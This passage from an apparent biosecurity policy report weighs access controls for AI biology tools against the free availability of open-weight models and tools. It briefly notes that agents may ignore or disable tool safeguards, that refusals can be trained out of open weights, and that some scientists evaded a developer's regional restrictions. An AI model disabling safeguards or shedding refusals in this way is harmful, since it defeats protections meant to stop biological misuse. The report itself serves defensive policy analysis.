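Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that judging legitimacy by the usual signs disadvantages newer, poorer and less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. A researcher at a new institute in a low-income country may have few publications, no large grant and a web page that the host's staff have never seen, even if the work is excellent. The interviews don't show how many qualified people are excluded this way, but the select agent rules and the Canadian case suggest that delays most affect people who work across borders.

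Some people may prefer not to apply. International users might not trust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee thought that some scientists would withhold their names for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A host cannot tell these honest scientists from impostors who refuse to give a name.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has to solve these problems for an AI platform it is now building. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, write that the platform would help with every stage of making a vaccine, from tracking a new pathogen to applying for approval. Users would need stricter verification for riskier data and tools. CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access, especially during an outbreak, and plans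 to define clear, objective criteria in advance.

CEPI and the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user or legitimate institution to depend on local context. They also wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee those decisions.

Objective criteria and attention to local context are in tension. A fixed list of accepted documents applies the same rule to everyone but favours applicants from countries whose institutions issue those documents. A reviewer who considers context can accept other evidence, but may also favour familiar names. CEPI could reconcile the two by setting what an applicant has to prove and letting regional reviewers decide which local documents prove it. Technical development of the platform is only beginning,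 so there are no results yet.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026) describes "gray zone" actors, whom verification programmes rarely consider. These are hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers without biosafety capacity, who handle dangerous materials at or beyond the margins of standard safety rules and whose intentions are harmless or unclear. GovAI expects AI to increase their number by making advanced biology easier, and worries more about accidents in this group than about attacks.

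GovAI proposes that users of the riskiest models and tools should have to show a biosafety certificate or a similar assurance. This makes sense for a laboratory that will make what the model designs. But gray-zone actors are the least likely to have a certificate, and refusing them access to one model won't stop their experiments and would leave some without the safety advice that a good model could have given them. A certificate is more likely to make them safer if they can get one cheaply, for example through a free course and an inspection by a nearby university. People who only use computers could sign a declaration that they do no laboratory work, and lose access if it proved false.

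### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to accept several kinds of proof, as dbGaP did. Of the 80 dbGaP users surveyed, all of whom had obtained data, only 13 reported full approval from an ethics board. Another 30 had a faster review, and 28 came from institutions that had waived approval or never required it. If dbGaP had required full board approval, most of these researchers would have needed a document their own institutions considered unnecessary. The survey can't show whether this flexibility let in anyone who misused the data.

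Sponsorship of outsiders has a less encouraging record. People who spoke to Berger and colleagues suggested that scientists could use another institution's laboratory if their own gave up select agents. But most hosts required full clearance even for visitors already cleared by their own institution. Several institutions then ended or greatly reduced their visitor programmes because of the time and expense. Sponsorship of AI users could fail for the same reason unless sponsors can rely on existing checks by others or are paid to do new ones.

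Hosted access has better support. Scientists analyse data remotely on the dementia platform, and if the data is already on the platform, they usually get access within 24 hours of completing the agreement. About 90% of the studies accept the same standard contract, so applicants don't have to negotiate a separate one with each. But hosting speeds up only the last step, and the median applicant still waits 28 days for the committee.

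A host can shorten that wait by separating easy requests from hard ones. *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* (2018) describes a diabetes research project with three levels of review. A small group looked at every request and approved the straightforward ones immediately. More complicated requests went to the full committee, and the hardest went to the project's management board. People who had written the access policy sat on the first group, so they noticed when a rule didn't fit real cases and could change it. The project reports that the system was quick, but its applicants were partners who already knew one another, and a service open to strangers would have fewer easy cases.

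Many of the laboratories that dropped select agents did so because of cost, so funding would also help. The people Berger and colleagues interviewed asked for dedicated compliance funding and for central safety offices to take over scientists' paperwork. An AI company could similarly pay for identity checks and help small laboratories write the policies it requires.

There is the least evidence about appeals. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recommended an advisory committee through which researchers could tell the government how the rules were working. This would help identify bad rules, but it wouldn't give a rejected applicant a second decision. An appeals body should publish how often it overturns refusals, because a high rate would show that the first reviewers were too strict.

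Researchers also need a way to challenge the restriction itself. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, point out that the US government has published criteria for adding an agent to the select agent list but no clear steps for removing one. The only two changes to the top tier since 2012 were additions. Restrictions can also perpetuate themselves by discouraging research into vaccines and treatments that might make an agent less dangerous. Plague bacteria, which Harris ordered in 1995, are still in the top tier, although Wells and colleagues consider modern treatment and sanitation very effective against them.

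Wells and colleagues want the government to set thresholds, such as the availability of a good vaccine, that would trigger a review of an agent's status. They compare this with the US list of endangered species, which has published criteria for both adding and removing a species. When an AI developer restricts a subject, it could likewise state what test result or new safeguard would lead it to lift the restriction.

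## How freely available models limit what access controls can achieve

One good reason to lift a restriction is that people can already get the same capability elsewhere for free. A tool's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond the best free alternative.

In the cost-benefit model, a free alternative lowers u. The tool in the earlier example has 100,000 legitimate users and two malicious ones, and a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If the tool gives an attacker a 1% chance of success, the best control depends on the attacker's chance of success with a free tool.

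| Chance of success with the best free tool | Extra chance from the restricted tool | uH | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 percentage point | $100 million | Identity check |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | $50 million | Identity check |
| 0.9% | 0.1 points | $10 million | Registration |
| 0.99% | 0.01 points | $1 million | None |

The restricted tool is equally capable in every row, so a scale based only on capability would give all four cases the same rank.

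### How many risky biological tools are already open

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries (a later review gives 1,107) and picked 57 of the most advanced across eight categories, such as protein engineering and pathogen property prediction. They scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

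RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", meaning high concern. It reports that several of these can do things like predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were "Amber" and needed a case-by-case assessment, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

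That share partly reflects the scoring method, because availability counts towards the score and so helps make a tool Red. It also rests on only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would move it by nearly eight percentage points. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers apparently weren't restricting the dangerous tools more than the harmless ones.

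Managed access can do little about the eight open tools, but it could still matter for the other five and for unreleased tools. But the 57 tools came from 24 countries, so one developer's restriction can lose its value when a developer elsewhere releases something similar.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is a later, broader inventory, but it provides less information about danger. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, or 1.4% excluding leading language models. Most biological models probably don't need safeguards, so these percentages alone don't show that developers were careless.

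About 23% of the models had open weights, while 46% came with their training data and 28% with their training code. A skilled team could probably run more than that 23%, because most of the models are small and a team with both the code and the data can train its own copy. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power, which suggests that a developer with unpublished data can stay ahead for longer than one with only more computing power.

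### How far open-weight language models lag behind

The gap between open-weight and closed general language models is usually measured as the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

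Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend a lot on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag than the general index shows. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

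There is no good measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio says that closed models lead by about four months, but this looks like the general figure rather than a measurement of biological skill. The best biology-specific example is a single tool, Boltz-1. Teran reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that this open rival to AlphaFold 3 came out six months after it. Boltz-1 gave another option to company scientists who couldn't download AlphaFold 3's weights because of its affiliation rule. Predicting protein structures is fairly low-risk, though, and the lag could be quite different for a tool trained on new pathogen data.

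A general index could mislead in either direction here, partly because models refuse some questions. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, it compared the results with those of older models, including Claude Opus 4, which had refused more than 90% of the questions in a test about especially dangerous human pathogens. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a closed model looks much weaker than it is, and open models seem to have caught up. If testers leave out the refused questions, they compare models on different questions. OpenAI switched off its external biology filter for SecureBio's test, which helps, but the model itself still refused many of the protein-design tasks.

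Open-weight developers are also limited by data. They can train models on public code and mathematics, but they can't easily get unpublished laboratory results. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. It also reports that purpose-built biological tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. So the free alternative to a restricted chatbot may be a small specialised tool that isn't listed in any general index.

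A malicious user also cares whether a model will answer. The best open-weight model in BioTIER refused fewer than half of the restricted questions, and anyone with the weights can train away the remaining refusals. A model that answers is more useful to an attacker than one that is three months ahead but refuses. To find out what a control prevents, testers therefore have to compare the closed and open models with safeguards removed from both.

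### Do controls only inconvenience honest users?

A critic can argue from these facts that controls on hosted models mostly burden honest people, because an attacker can avoid the identity check by downloading a free tool, while a vaccine researcher using a hosted model still has to complete it.

AI agents strengthen this argument. Many biological tools are hard to use, which has given some protection even when the tools are free. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents can help people choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. Agents may also be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or restore abilities that a developer filtered out. Safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

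Supporters of access controls reply that a delay is worth having. If open models are 93 days behind, a restriction keeps each new capability from most attackers for about three months. Whether that helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Anthropic revised its biology filter in about eight weeks, so some software can be improved quickly enough. But the US policy on synthetic DNA won't bind NIH-funded buyers until 250 days after the government issued it, long after a three-month delay would end.

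The delay also means that controls always cover the most capable systems, though the capabilities they cover keep changing. This is useful if the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones can't, as Anthropic feared with Fable 5, but it doesn't restrict access to a capability that open models already have.

Many people can't run a large model on their own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even stored at four bits per parameter, it needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. But an attacker could rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and not all such companies check their customers properly.

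The point about size hardly applies to biological tools. Most of those in Epoch AI's inventory have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and many of these would fit on a good laptop. The main obstacle to using them is lack of skill, and agents are making that skill less necessary.

The best control depends on the share of attackers who can use the free tool. In the third row of the table, the free tool gives a 0.9% chance of success, and registration is the best control. Suppose that half of the attackers can't get the free tool to work and would have no chance without the restricted one. The average extra chance then rises from 0.1 to 0.55 percentage points, uH rises to $55 million, and the identity check becomes worthwhile again.

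On present evidence, the case for delay is fairly good for the strongest hosted language models and tools built on unpublished data, but poor for a biological tool with a close open equivalent, particularly one that an agent can operate.

### Evidence that would settle it

Most uplift studies don't compare restricted models with freely available ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. This doesn't show what a restricted model adds, because an open-weight model might have helped just as much.

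A better trial would add a third group with the best open-weight model and free biological tools. If that group did as well as the group with an unrestricted closed model, controls on the closed model would be preventing very little. If it did much worse, the critics would be wrong, at least for now. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices, since the newest models may help experts most. Researchers would need to repeat it as open models improve.

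Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, then compared it with other open and closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level for biology.

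This kind of test is sensible, but it can miss a gradual rise in risk if developers measure each release only against the free models of the day. If every release is allowed to raise an attacker's chances of success by 10%, ten releases in a row can multiply those chances by 2.6, though each one looked harmless. Developers should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the free tools of 2025.

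The scientists whose misuse Anthropic reported got around the company's regional restrictions to use Claude, even though capable open-weight models were available. They evidently thought Claude was worth the trouble, though perhaps only because it was more convenient. Knowing what such users did after a ban would tell us more. If they carried on at the same pace with an open model, the ban achieved little beyond alerting the authorities.

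### Reviewing tiers as free tools improve

Access tiers should therefore depend on how much a tool adds to what is already freely available, an amount that changes over time. Carter and Butchello want developers to revisit a tool's risk level but don't set a schedule.

For general language models, a yearly review of restrictions would be too slow. If an open model catches up after 93 days, a restriction reviewed once a year could stay in place for another 272 days with little benefit. Reviewing it every three months would cut that delay to three months at most. A specialised tool trained on unpublished data may keep its lead for years, so a yearly review would probably be enough, with an extra one whenever a serious open rival appears. Restricting the data, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would, could make that lead last longer.

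Someone has to track when rival tools appear. RAND is developing a Risk Index Observatory that would continuously track new biological tools and publish summaries for the public, with more detailed assessments for governments. It would also give developers a calculator to estimate a tool's risk from its features and how they plan to release it. A small laboratory, which could hardly read every new paper, could use the observatory to decide when to review an access tier.

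A developer shouldn't lift a restriction just because an open rival model exists. Reviewers should first check that the open model performs about as well as the restricted one on the dangerous task, and that the people the control was stopping can use it. The developer can then loosen controls on the hosted version first, because it can tighten them again if the reviewers turn out to be wrong. Releasing the weights can wait, because it can't be undone.

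If nobody carries out a scheduled review, the restriction on a low-risk tool could expire. Restrictions on the most dangerous tools should continue, but the developer should have to disclose publicly that the review is overdue. Without a rule like this, a restriction can easily remain after the reason for it has gone, as may have happened with plague bacteria on the select agent list.

Reviews should sometimes make access stricter. A tool that was safe when only specialists could operate it may belong in a more restricted tier once an agent can run it for a beginner, so the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to keep reassessing agents and biological tools in combination.

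When free tools match the restricted ones, the stricter checks should move to the physical steps, above all DNA synthesis, because a supplier can check an order whichever model produced the design. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can detect some sequences that AI has rewritten or that a customer has split into fragments, though suppliers will have to keep updating it.

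These checks won't stop everyone either. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead.

Many DNA buyers will still be outside the US rules when those rules take effect in 2027. Restricting access to a model until the law improves makes sense only while the model offers something that free tools don't. Once free tools match it, the restriction keeps out honest biologists, while an attacker can still take a design from a free tool to an unregulated supplier.
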